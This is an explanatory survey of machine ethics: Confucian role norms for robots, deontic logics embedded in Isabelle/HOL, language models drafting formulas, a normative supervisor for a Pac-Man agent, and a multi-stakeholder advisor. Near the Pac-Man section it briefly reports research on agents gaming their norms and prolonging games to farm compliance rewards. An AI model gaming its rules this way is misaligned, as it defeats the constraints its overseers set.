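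The researchers noticed a further problem with reasons based on roles. A robot that says a good teacher does not give students answers may imply that it would be fine for someone else to. The researchers treat this as a communication problem and suggest that robots should consider what would follow if their role were different. In their system, though, the implication is accurate, because the stored norm binds only teachers.

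A robot may also have to respond to wrongs that nobody asked it to take part in. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) gives an example in which a robot might be expected to call out someone who verbally abuses a teammate for an accidental mistake. Mott and Williams (2023) used a narrative survey to explore what people assume and suggest about robots that intervene in such situations.

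### The lottery tickets

One laboratory experiment measured people's behaviour as well as their opinions of the robot. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, Boyoung Kim (a psychologist), Wen and colleagues recruited 73 undergraduates at George Mason University in the United States and analysed the data from 61. The students spent about 15 minutes typing invoices into a computer, and each received nine raffle tickets for $50 gift cards. A humanoid robot called Pepper then told them about a fund for fellow students in difficulty and advised them to donate tickets.

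Pepper gave 31 students duty-based advice, saying that every human is obligated to follow moral principles and that the relevant principle is to help people in need. It told the other 30 that they had responsibilities as members of the university's community, that a friend might be among those in need, and that their role as a friend required them to help. Pepper then shut down, and the students privately marked the tickets they wanted to give away.

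The median donation was seven tickets after the role-based advice and four after the duty-based advice. The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The *p*-value was .048 in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about .096, above the usual threshold of .05.

The researchers also expected students who felt closer to their fellow students to give more. After the role-based advice, closeness made no difference. After the duty-based advice, students who felt closer tended to give less, with a correlation of −0.61. Kim and colleagues speculate that the duty-based advice put people off, and that those who had given little then claimed to feel close to others to restore their self-image. This is possible, since the students rated their closeness after donating.

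No group decided without advice, so the role-based message may have encouraged giving, or the duty-based one may have discouraged it. The messages also differed in more than their ethics, since only one mentioned the student's own friends and university. A charity might get the same result by appealing to school spirit. Kim and colleagues add that such appeals could lead to favouritism if a donor had to choose between insiders and outsiders. All the participants were students in the United States, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice would work differently where Confucianism has shaped everyday life. However, in *Assessing the Similarity of Injunctive Norm Profiles across Different Social Roles*, Buchtel, Ma and Guan (2019) found that relationships affect which behaviour seems appropriate in both the United States and China.

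Even a much stronger result would show only which words persuade people to give, not whether they have a duty to give or what that duty is based on.

### The gentleman is not a vessel

Many Confucian scholars think the whole project is a mistake. Seok explains their objection with a line from the *Analects*, "the gentleman is not a vessel". A vessel is a tool with a limited use, and so is a machine that follows programmed rules of conduct. Virtue requires judgement about each situation, and people develop it by living with others. Liu quotes a similar remark, that the superior person is not absolutely for or against anything but does what is right.

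Two of the examples above support this objection. Liu's fourth rule requires a robot to be flexible and make the decision most appropriate to the situation. The rule doesn't specify what is appropriate, so nothing follows from it until someone supplies that judgement. A norm such as O greet(*x*, *y*) can express that a greeting is due, but in Wen and colleagues' system, greeting people doesn't change the robot, even after a thousand greetings. For Confucius, much of the reason for practising *li* is that it changes the person.

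A modest reply is that rules can set the limits of a role and leave the rest to judgement. A teacher must not give out answers in an exam, for example, but has to judge when to help a struggling student and when to wait. Confucius gave some instructions that look like rules, including "Do not impose on others what you would not wish for yourself." This reply seems right, but it gives logic a much smaller part than Confucians give to character.

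Another reply, suggested by Zhu and colleagues' approach, is that the robot need not be virtuous if it helps people become virtuous. This claim concerns effects over months or years, but the experiments so far have lasted a single session.

Seok and Liu themselves answer that machines can learn. Liu would combine general principles with stored examples of how virtuous people behaved, so that a robot, instead of applying a flat ban on lying, could work out what a trustworthy person would do. Seok thinks a system could develop dispositions suited to each role by interacting with people as their adviser or companion. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also says machine ethicists should ask how agents could learn role obligations inspired by *ren*. If this works, a Confucian machine will be feasible, but the learned part will not be a deontic logic, and nobody will be able to tell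 from it which norm led to a decision.

Language models have learned a great deal about relationships from human writing, but their decisions do not always reflect it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models predicted that people would give loyalty more weight as a relationship became closer, while the models' own decisions hardly took loyalty into account. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people's judgements shifted considerably when someone broke the law for a parent rather than a stranger, but many models' judgements shifted less. Some of the better models did respond to closeness when it involved a clear duty of care, as with a sibling in rehabilitation. Whether the others are at fault depends on their intended role, since a judge, unlike a friend, should disregard such relationships.

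## Can one program reason in many deontic logics?

Kumārila's logic has an operator for elective duties, the Talmudic logic does not treat negation classically, and Olson's Kantian logic applies its operators to maxims. A machine reasoning in all three would seem to need a separate program for each. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, write that teachers usually present each new logic with its own notation, rules of proof and, if any exists, software.

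Writing a theorem prover from scratch is slow, specialised work, and much of it might be wasted because nobody has settled which deontic logic is best. Benzmüller and colleagues therefore reuse existing provers. Their framework, LogiKEy (from "logic and knowledge engineering"), defines each logic inside a more expressive one, higher-order logic (HOL). This definition, called an embedding, lets any program that can reason in HOL reason in the embedded logic too.

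First-order logic can make general claims about things, such as "everyone who borrows a car returns it". Higher-order logic (HOL) can also make general claims about properties and functions, which is enough to describe another logic's sentences, worlds and notion of truth. Benzmüller and colleagues mainly use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks proofs in HOL. Its Sledgehammer tool searches for proofs by passing a question to several automatic provers. Another tool, Nitpick, searches for a model, a small imaginary situation in which a given set of sentences is true.

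### A sentence as a function

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) describes the core idea of embedding standard deontic logic (SDL), which is to treat each sentence as a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". In the four-world model of the borrowed car, *r* ("you return the car by noon") returns "true" for w1 and w2, and "false" for w3 and w4.

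The operators then take a line each:

- ¬*p* = λ*w*. not *p*(*w*)
- O *p* = λ*w*. ∀*v* (R(*w*, *v*) → *p*(*v*))
- F *p* = O ¬*p*
- P *p* = ¬O ¬*p*

λ*w* means "the function that takes a world *w* and returns the following", and R(*w*, *v*) means that *v* is acceptable from *w*. To evaluate O *r* at w4, the second line checks *r* at the acceptable worlds, w1 and w2, and returns "true".

One more line, ∀*w* ∃*v* R(*w*, *v*), requires every world to have at least one acceptable world. Axiom D is then provable, so it doesn't have to be added separately. Axiom K is provable even without that line. The whole logic takes about twenty lines of code.

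To change the logic, one changes these lines. In Åqvist's system E, one of the logics that rank worlds, conditional obligation becomes

O(A/B) = λ*w*. ∀*v* ((B(*v*) ∧ ∀*u* (B(*u*) → *v* ≥ *u*)) → A(*v*))

where *v* ≥ *u* means that *v* is at least as good as *u*. The part before the last arrow picks out the best worlds where B holds, and the formula requires A to hold in all of them. This embedding takes about thirty lines, and Isabelle's provers and Nitpick work with it unchanged.

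Some AI researchers distrust HOL because it is undecidable, which means that no program can answer every question about what follows in it. But a question from a simple logic usually stays simple after translation, and Isabelle can hand it to a specialised solver. The method still has gaps. One logic of action and time has only infinite models, so Nitpick, which searches only for finite ones, could not find any. Input/output logic is also harder to embed, because its norms are pairs without truth values. By 2019, researchers had tried only its simple-minded and basic operations.

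### Peter's data

Benzmüller and colleagues test the method on a small example from European data protection law, in which a company holds personal data about Peter, a European customer. Slightly simplified, the case has four parts.

1. The company must process Peter's data lawfully. (from the regulation)
2. If it does not, it must erase them. (from the regulation)
3. If it does, it must keep them. (from its contract with Peter)
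4. It has not processed them lawfully. (fact)

Let *l* stand for "the company processes the data lawfully" and *e* for "the company erases the data". The SDL version has the same form as Chisholm's story: O *l*, ¬*l* → O *e*, O(*l* → ¬*e*) and ¬*l*. Nitpick finds no model, and a prover derives a contradiction within milliseconds. Isabelle also proves that the company ought to erase the data, that it ought not to, and that someone ought to kill a woman called Mary, although none of the rules mentions killing.

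In system E, the rules become O(*l*/⊤), O(*e*/¬*l*) and O(¬*e*/*l*), where ⊤ is a tautology. Nitpick now finds a model, and the provers run out of time without deriving a contradiction. Nitpick also finds a situation in which all the rules hold and there is no duty to kill Mary.

| Result | What the designer learns |
|---|---|
| Proof of a conclusion | It follows from the rules as written. The proof also lists the rules it used, which can serve as an explanation. |
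| Countermodel | The conclusion does not follow, and the countermodel describes a case where the rules hold and the conclusion fails. |
| Model of the rules | The rules are consistent. |
| Proof of a contradiction | Everything follows, so no other proof from these rules is worth anything. |
| Time-out | Nothing definite. |

A contradiction alone doesn't show whether the rules or the logic caused it. Here the law makes sense, and SDL causes the contradiction. But if two regulations imposed opposite requirements in the same case, changing the logic might only hide a mistake that legislators should correct.

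Checking that the rules are consistent isn't enough either. In system E, the best worlds overall are ones where the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. O ¬*e* is therefore true, which means the company has a plain obligation to keep data it has already processed unlawfully. The duty to erase them remains conditional, because system E lacks factual detachment. A planner that acted only on plain obligations would therefore keep Peter's data. A designer who asked Isabelle only whether the rules were consistent would miss this problem, but asking whether O *e* or O ¬*e* follows should expose it.

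In this example, the provers and Nitpick stayed the same, but somebody had to rewrite all three rules as conditional obligations. A company that switched its machine from one tradition's logic to another's would also have to translate its rules again, and might have to make new decisions about what they mean.

In their course, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto have students test four ways of writing Chisholm's story in SDL. The tests, run in Isabelle, show that one version is inconsistent and that in each of the others at least one sentence follows from another, as logicians had already worked out by hand. A separate program draws Nitpick's models as diagrams of worlds and arrows, which are much easier to read than Nitpick's text output.

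### What makes an embedding faithful

A small mistake in the definition of O would produce correct proofs about the wrong logic. Researchers therefore try to show that an embedding is faithful. *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* (2026) defines a faithful embedding as one where a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Without this match, a machine might enforce duties that the original logic does not support or miss duties that follow from it.

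Benzmüller and colleagues proved this on paper for system E by matching each ranking of worlds with a model of HOL. They warn that a paper proof does not rule out bugs in the code, so they also recommend testing embeddings on standard problems.

More recently, researchers have used Isabelle to check faithfulness by embedding the same logic in two ways. In a "shallow" embedding, like the ones above, O is a function on sentences. In a "deep" embedding, formulas are data, and a separate function determines whether each one is true. The deep version stays close to a textbook definition of the logic, while the shallow one is easier for provers to use. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof that the two agree for propositional modal logic, the family to which SDL belongs. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) does the same for modal logic with "every" and "some".

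An embedding can be faithful to a logic even if the axioms people add to that logic are wrong. Singh's Kantian system uses an embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic, but the mistake is in its definition of a "well-formed" maxim, which belongs to an added axiom, so even a faithful embedding could not have prevented it.

### When a language model writes the formulas

People have to translate rules into formulas before Isabelle can use them, but a language model can now write the first draft. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) used LogiKEy to test whether the choice of logic affects how well this works.

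Each of their 103 problems has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion. Forty-seven concern bioethics, and the rest test such things as common sense, default assumptions and words like "must" and "may". A language model translated each problem into formulas, and Isabelle checked that they were well formed and consistent and then tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times.

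Farjami and colleagues compared first-order logic, SDL, system E and Carmo and Jones's logic, using the language models GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model. The best combination was SDL with GPT-4o, which produced a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 problems (77.67%). SDL also needed the fewest rounds of revision. First-order logic did worse overall but best on common-sense problems. One reason SDL did better overall is that it already contains the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", whereas in first-order logic the language model has to add it as a premise.

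SDL scored highest despite its paradoxes, but none of the dataset's categories is devoted to duties that arise from a violation, which SDL fails to represent properly. SDL also has a simpler notation. The language models made more syntax errors in the two conditional logics, so the scores partly measure how well a model writes each notation.

In one bioethical case, however, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid explanation. A patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. In first-order logic and SDL, the translation turned "is a reason for" into an unanalysed phrase with no logical connection to "ought". In system E, the translation started with a conditional duty but lost it during revision. With Carmo and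 Jones's logic, GPT-4o wrote each reason as a conditional duty and could then derive a plain duty to treat.

To reach this conclusion, GPT-4o added the premise that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. The whole case depends on this moral judgement, and Isabelle checked only that the conclusion followed from it. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how anyone should decide these cases. A success in their study therefore means that the model found premises from which the conclusion follows, which is much easier than finding premises that people would accept.

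Both language models were already old when the study appeared in January 2026. Farjami and colleagues say further work is needed to find out whether the results hold for other models. A newer model that made fewer syntax errors might do better with the richer logics, which could reduce or eliminate SDL's lead. The researchers also expect culturally specific norms to make formalisation harder, but they did not test this.

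### Could the other traditions' logics be embedded?

In 2019, Benzmüller and colleagues listed the embedded deontic logics as SDL, system E, Carmo and Jones's logic and parts of input/output logic. None came from a Sanskrit, Islamic or Jewish source. No Isabelle version of the Mīmāṃsā logics seems to have been published since. The rest of this section is therefore an inference from how logicians have defined these systems.

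The Mīmāṃsā logics look like the easiest to embed. The entries in Prabhākara's lists of obligations and prohibitions are pairs of sets of worlds, and in HOL a set of worlds is the same thing as a sentence, namely a function that returns "true" or "false" for each world. The definitions could be as short as these:

- O(A/B) = λ*w*. N_O(*w*, A, B)
- F(A/B) = λ*w*. N_F(*w*, A, B)

N_O(*w*, A, B) means that the pair (A, B) is on the list of obligations at *w*, and N_F(*w*, A, B) means that it is on the list of prohibitions. The principles governing the lists would become axioms about these two functions. Kumārila's logic would need a third function for elective duties. The line F *p* = O ¬*p* from the SDL embedding would be dropped, since Mīmāṃsā authors denied that a prohibition of *p* is equivalent to an obligation of ¬*p*.

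*Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) is a close precedent. It embeds Carmo and Jones's logic with a function that also takes two sets of worlds, a context and something that may be obligatory in it. Van Berkel and colleagues have proved that the axioms of all three Mīmāṃsā logics match their models, so it is clear exactly what a faithful embedding would have to match. Maṇḍana's logic uses ordinary relations between worlds, plus one set of worlds where bad karma grows and another where it shrinks. Each of the four conditions in his definition of an instrument should take one line to encode. The logic of permission by Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) would also need a way to compare worlds, much as system E does.

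For the Talmudic logic, the main change would be to negation. The stages of an intuitionistic model can play the part of worlds:

¬*p* = λ*s*. ∀*t* (*s* ≤ *t* → not *p*(*t*))

Here *s* ≤ *t* means that *t* is either stage *s* or a later stage. The recommendation to return the plain handkerchief, ¬¬O_T *r*, would then remain weaker than the obligation O_T *r*. Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson published an embedding of intuitionistic logic in HOL in 2010, so this part is well understood. But as Ciabattoni and colleagues point out, the Talmudic logic resolves conflicts between obligations using a mechanism outside the logic itself. Abraham's tables would have to go into the layer above the logic, and rabbis would still have to fill them in.

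Ibn Ḥazm's table of rewards and sanctions would be easy to embed as five definitions. Rahman and colleagues' fuller version is a poor fit for HOL because it treats every act-type as a type whose members are individual performances, while HOL has only simple types and cannot create a new one for each proposition. Proof assistants such as Lean and Agda have richer type systems and would probably suit this version better. Benzmüller and colleagues prefer Isabelle because it automates more of the proof work, but their method does not depend on Isabelle. They have already moved another of their embeddings, of Gödel's argument for the existence of God, to Lean.

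A philosopher might object that defining every logic in classical HOL makes classical logic the real authority and the variety superficial. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto reply that they chose HOL for practical reasons and that even this choice could be revised. The handkerchief example supports their reply to some extent, because classical reasoning about stages does not make the two negations cancel inside the Talmudic logic. The reply is less likely to satisfy Rahman and colleagues, who object to describing norms with possible worlds at all, because the usual embeddings turn sentences into functions on worlds.

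### What Isabelle cannot check

Even in Peter's case, the formulas leave out part of the law. The regulation requires the company to erase the data "without delay", but the formula contains only the duty to erase them, so a machine that planned to erase them in ten years would comply with it. Other legal terms are deliberately vague, so that courts can interpret them case by case. Benzmüller and colleagues accept that their method does not remove this problem, and recommend that logicians work with lawyers, ethicists and people who know the application.

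Isabelle can still help with interpretation, because users can quickly check what a reading implies. When researchers embedded the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects in Isabelle, they found a previously unnoticed paradox. The same method might have helped with the Mīmāṃsā axioms, where the original P1 conflicts with the later principle that a command can concern only what people are able to leave undone. A prover given both principles and a single duty should find the contradiction at once.

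Isabelle could not have determined which of the two to change, because that depends on what the texts mean. It can list the consequences of P1, but only someone who reads the Sanskrit can judge whether Mīmāṃsā authors would have accepted them.

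## How does a machine act when its rules or its stakeholders conflict?

Most of the logics described so far only produce a list of obligations. A machine also has to choose an action, sometimes many times a second. If several actions are permitted, it needs to pick the most useful one. If none is permitted, it still has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice and may break a rule. The problem gets harder when the rules come from people who disagree.

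### Rules that give way

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions and priorities, and programs can reason with it quickly. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with three kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule, written ⇒, applies unless something overrides it. A defeater, written ⇝, can only block a defeasible rule, so it creates a permission but not a duty.

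Suppose a hospital gives a robot these rules:

- r1: night ⇒ O ¬speak (at night the robot must keep quiet)
- r2: awake ⇝ speak (it may speak if the patient is awake)
- r3: fire ⇒ O speak (it must speak if there is a fire)
- r3 > r1 (the fire rule takes priority over the night rule)

| Situation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Night | The robot must keep quiet. |
| Night, and the patient is awake | It may speak or keep quiet. |
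| Night, and there is a fire | It must speak. |
| Night and a fire, but without the priority | Neither duty follows. |

To prove in this logic that the robot must speak, the program finds an applicable rule for speaking, lists the applicable rules against it, and checks that a stronger rule beats each of those. Here r3 beats r1. Whereas contradictory duties imply everything in SDL, here, without the priority, the two rules block each other and neither duty follows. A robot with a permissive default could then keep quiet during a fire, so somebody has to supply the priority. It may come from the authority behind each rule, or from specificity, as in Kumārila's principle.

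Agata Ciabattoni, whose group formalised the Mīmāṃsā texts, co-wrote the 2022 paper. But its logic still defines "forbidden" as "obligatory not to", a definition that Mīmāṃsā authors rejected.

### A vegan Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested their system on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each of 97 food pellets and 500 for clearing the maze, but loses a point with every move. Two ghosts wander at random and kill Pac-Man on contact. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are scared for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers imposed a norm, taken from an earlier experiment, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

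They first trained a program to play by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It played 250 games with no norm in force and learned to hunt scared ghosts. They then added a "normative supervisor", which does the following before every move:

1. It turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into logical facts.
2. It adds constitutive norms, which specify what counts as what. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, for instance, moving north counts as eating it.
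3. It uses SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, to work out which moves are forbidden.
4. It removes those moves, and the trained program picks the best of the rest.

Since the ghosts are unpredictable, the supervisor treats any move that might end in eating one as a violation. These are the averages over 1,000 games:

| Norms in force | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
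|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts ("vegan") | 90.7% | 1209.9 | 0.04 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost ("vegetarian") | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0.79, all orange |
| Vegan, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 |
| Vegan, and keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175.0 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts Pac-Man ate by about 98% and his score by about 400 points. About 350 of those points were the value of the ghosts he no longer ate. Pac-Man won about as often as before, and the theorem prover took about a thousandth of a second per move.

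The last two rows show what happens when a norm interferes with the task. Some of the food lies in the areas around the power pellets, so a Pac-Man that keeps out of those areas can't win. Avoiding only the pellets shouldn't prevent it from winning, but the trained program has no information about the norms. It may still rank a move highest after the supervisor has removed it, and its second choice may be to stand still. Pac-Man can stay stuck like this until a ghost catches it.

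The design is modular, so engineers can change the norms without retraining the program. They can also replace the reasoner, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) did with one based on answer set programming. The design enforced norms fairly successfully when tested in the game, but Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues admit in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful ethical norms.

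### When every move breaks a rule

Neufeld and colleagues proved that vegan Pac-Man lacks a compliant move only when it is between two scared ghosts in a corridor or in a dead end with one ghost at the exit. To find the lesser evil in these positions, the supervisor treats each move in turn as obligatory, counts the norms that apply and the norms that this would defeat, and recommends the move with the best difference between the two counts. The researchers took the idea from another of Kumārila's principles, which is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

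Choosing the action that breaks the fewest norms works in a game with one or two norms, but it would be dangerous on a road. Suppose a car can either hit a cyclist or cross a solid line while sounding its horn without good reason. The first breaks one norm and the second breaks two, so a simple count favours hitting the cyclist. The count also depends on how the norms are written, since splitting one norm into two doubles its weight.

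A contrary-to-duty obligation can give better guidance. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still, a mild version of Forrester's gentle murder. In one recorded position where Pac-Man was trapped, moving east or west now broke two norms and staying put broke only one, so the supervisor recommended staying put.

They also tried a permission that takes effect after a violation: once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost, it could eat as many as it liked. In 1,000 games it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. The researchers suggest that the extra rewards led Pac-Man into more traps. The small rise in violations, from at most 43 to 55, could be chance, but it is reasonable to worry that such a permission leads to more violations. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz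 (2026) calls this sort of problem "norm avoidance", where a learning agent may game its norms, for example by bringing about a situation in which a norm no longer applies.

### Training with penalties

An agent that learned the norms along with the game could plan ahead. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) moved toward this by using the supervisor during training, in a tiny maze with one ghost. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) then worked on widening the range of norms such agents can learn.

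The most recent version drops the theorem prover. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) use temporal logic to describe what would violate each norm, and deduct points for each violation. They compare this to Anderson's idea of defining duty by what brings a violation. Penalizing violations works better than rewarding compliance, because an agent that earns points for complying may learn to prolong the game to collect more.

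They used neural networks and a smaller maze, where Pac-Man could eat up to four ghosts. Without penalties, an agent trained with DQN ate 3.7 ghosts per game, won 84% of its games and scored 1490 on average. With a penalty for eating ghosts, it ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games, won 93% and scored 869. Two methods from 2025, which plan corrections with answer set programming, had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game and slightly lower scores.

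The researchers also gave Pac-Man two norms that conflict. The "hungry" norm required it to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and took priority over the vegan norm. An agent trained with another method, PPO, came close to the intended behaviour, breaking the hungry norm in under 4% of games and usually eating exactly one ghost. With the same norms and penalties, the DQN agent broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and won only 18%. In defeasible deontic logic, the rules and priorities determine which duty prevails, whereas with penalties the behaviour also depends on the learning method, and nobody can tell from the network why the agent gave up one norm for another.

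Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also argue against strict priorities. If avoiding collisions always comes first, the best policy for a self-driving car is to stay in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm in return for far fewer violations of a lesser one. This is sensible for traffic, but a community that regards a norm as absolute might not accept more violations of it, however many lesser violations that would prevent.

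### A council of stakeholders

Whoever wrote Pac-Man's norms could also rank them, but a household device answers to several parties, none of whom has an obvious right to rank the others. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a component that represents each party by its own set of norms and looks for a recommendation the parties can agree on. Leendert van der Torre, who co-invented input/output logic, is a co-author.

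The advisor uses formal argumentation, in which an argument is a chain of norms leading from known facts to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if their conclusions conflict. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. The advisor looks for the largest acceptable sets. If duties in different sets conflict, there is a dilemma.

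In the main example, a smart speaker sold in Norway records what people say at home and picks up signs of a serious danger to society. Three stakeholders each supply two norms.

| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| The law | A manufacturer's device must comply with the law. Companies doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. |
| The user | A device that collects data must protect privacy. A device that detects a serious danger must report it. |
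| The manufacturer | A device that detects a serious danger must collect data without asking permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

Liao and colleagues also list which conclusions conflict. The arguments for privacy and legal compliance attack each other, as do those for privacy and collecting data. The argument for collecting data also attacks the one for legal compliance, and the argument for privacy attacks the one for reporting, but neither of these attacks is mutual.

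Taken separately, the stakeholders give three incompatible recommendations: comply with the law (the law), collect data (the manufacturer), and protect privacy (the user). The user's recommendation is to protect privacy because the user's own privacy argument defeats the argument for reporting. The advisor then has three ways to resolve the dilemma.

| Step | Change to the graph | Acceptable sets of duties |
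|---|---|---|
| Weigh the existing arguments together | Adds attacks between stakeholders | collect and report; or protect privacy |
| Combine the stakeholders' norms | Adds an argument, with its attacks | comply with the law and the GDPR, and report; or collect and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Rank the stakeholders | Removes three attacks and adds one | comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

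When the advisor weighs the arguments together, legal compliance is no longer acceptable. The argument for collecting data attacks it, and only the privacy argument could defend it, but privacy and compliance attack each other. Reporting becomes acceptable again because the argument for collecting data defends it against the privacy argument.

Combining the norms produces an argument that no stakeholder could construct alone. The manufacturer's norm makes the company a business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. This new argument and the one for collecting data attack each other. The new argument thereby defends legal compliance, which becomes an option again. This leaves the speaker worse off, because it now has three options instead of two.

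The last step uses rules that rank stakeholders according to the situation. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. It also outranks the user when there is a serious danger, but otherwise the user outranks the law. In the example, these rules remove the attacks on legal compliance by the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. They also remove the attack on the GDPR argument, and legal compliance now attacks collecting data. This leaves only one acceptable set of arguments, so the speaker reports the danger. If the user asks why it did not protect their privacy, the speaker can answer that legal compliance took precedence because of the danger.

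The result is odd, though, because the speaker complies with the GDPR, a data protection law, while refusing to protect privacy. This happens because the list of conflicts includes the pair of privacy and "the law" but not the pair of privacy and the GDPR. If the speaker knows there is no danger, the same procedure leads it to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but not to comply with "the law".

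Combining norms does work in a second version of the example, where the law permits businesses in Norway not to protect privacy. According to Liao and colleagues, this permission defeats both the argument for privacy and the argument for collecting data, so the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger. But their list of conflicts supports only the defeat of the privacy argument. If the argument for collecting data stands, the speaker would still report the danger, but would also collect data without permission and no longer comply with the law. A small change to the list can reverse the advice, so whoever writes it has as much influence as any stakeholder.

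### Who chooses and ranks the stakeholders?

Liao and colleagues assume that the ranking rules are given. In the speaker's case, neither of the earlier steps resolved the dilemma, so whoever wrote the ranking decided the outcome. The choice of stakeholders matters too. The example leaves out visitors, whom the speaker also records, although Liao and colleagues write that people who merely share a space with a machine should have a say.

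Someone also has to decide what counts as a serious danger. The example treats this as a fact, though according to a footnote people could dispute it. In a country where blasphemy is a crime, the authorities might class a joke at the dinner table as a danger to society, and the law would then rank above the household. Liao and colleagues partly guard against this by preventing a stakeholder from using its own description of the situation to move up the ranking if another stakeholder successfully disputes that description.

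In a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues point out that a device's stakeholders can change during its lifetime, which is a good reason not to settle such conflicts before selling it. Keeping each stakeholder's norms separate makes it possible to add or remove a stakeholder, and to see who supported each decision. A written ranking is also easier to criticise than one hidden in a product's default settings.

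However, the definitions seem to contain a loophole. A permission always defeats a contrary obligation, no matter who issued either one, and the ranking rules compare only arguments of the same kind. The manufacturer could therefore add a norm that permits its devices not to protect privacy. This would defeat the user's privacy argument at the first step, and no ranking of stakeholders could restore it. Liao and colleagues let permissions win because they treat permissions as exceptions to rules. That makes sense when the permission comes from the same authority as the obligation, or from a higher one, but a company should not be able to exempt itself from its customers' rules.

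### Can a list of norms represent a tradition?

Liao and colleagues see an advantage in the advisor needing only a stakeholder's norms, not the moral theory behind them. For example, a Kantian and a utilitarian can both contribute the norm that a device should protect privacy. This works well when stakeholders' norms differ in content, and the ranking rules let the advisor handle differences in priority.

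It works much less well for differences of structure. All stakeholders must use the same language, with the same list of conflicts and the same three kinds of norm (constitutive norms, obligations and permissions). Kumārila's elective duties would have to become obligations or be left out. The Talmudic recommendation to return a plain handkerchief would become either a duty or a mere permission. Ibn Ḥazm's five categories would not fit either, because the language cannot record that one permitted act is better than another. The advisor could therefore misrepresent some stakeholders even if it treated them all even-handedly.

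The format also requires people to foresee the situations that matter. A Kantian could not submit the categorical imperative, only verdicts on cases somebody had already tested. A Confucian who thinks that a good person judges each situation afresh would have even less to submit. Liao and colleagues accept that stakeholders must predict sensitive situations, but reply that legislators have the same problem and amend the law when something new comes up. This is a fair defence of the advisor as a kind of legislation, but many traditions regard morality as more than legislation.

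Somebody must also represent the tradition. Prabhākara and Kumārila agreed that nobody should perform the śyena but disagreed about whether the Vedas make it a duty, so a single "Mīmāṃsā" stakeholder would have to take sides. However, the advisor allows a stakeholder's norms to conflict, as the user's do in the example. A tradition could also have several representatives, which would do little harm because an argument doesn't become stronger when more people make it.

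### Would a vote be fairer?

For the same reason, the advisor does not weigh norms by how many people hold them. A norm held by one household counts as much as one held by a whole country, unless a ranking rule gives one of them priority. Liao and colleagues reject majority rule but give little explanation. Majority rule would not help in their example, since each of the three stakeholders initially recommends something different.

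Voting can also produce incoherent results when people vote on reasons as well as actions. Suppose three communities consider whether a speaker should report a conversation.

| Community | Is it a threat? | Must the speaker report threats? | Should it report this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each community's judgments are consistent, but the majority holds that this is a threat, that the speaker must report threats, and that it should not report this one. These judgments contradict each other, so a machine could not use them to explain its decision. Voting only on actions avoids the contradiction but leaves the decision unexplained, and a small community could lose every vote on the matters it cares about most.

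The advisor can also refuse to decide, by accepting only arguments that survive without taking sides in any unresolved conflict. In the speaker's case, before any ranking, the only such argument is that the company does business in Norway, which imposes no duty. The speaker then falls back on its ordinary program, which the manufacturer wrote. Refusing to decide is therefore neutral only if the default is acceptable to everyone, or if the machine can wait and ask someone, which a speaker often can but a car usually can't.

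Liao and colleagues mention an off switch that would let users disconnect the advisor. The switch gives the user a veto over every other stakeholder, including the law, so it would suit a device that affects only its owner.

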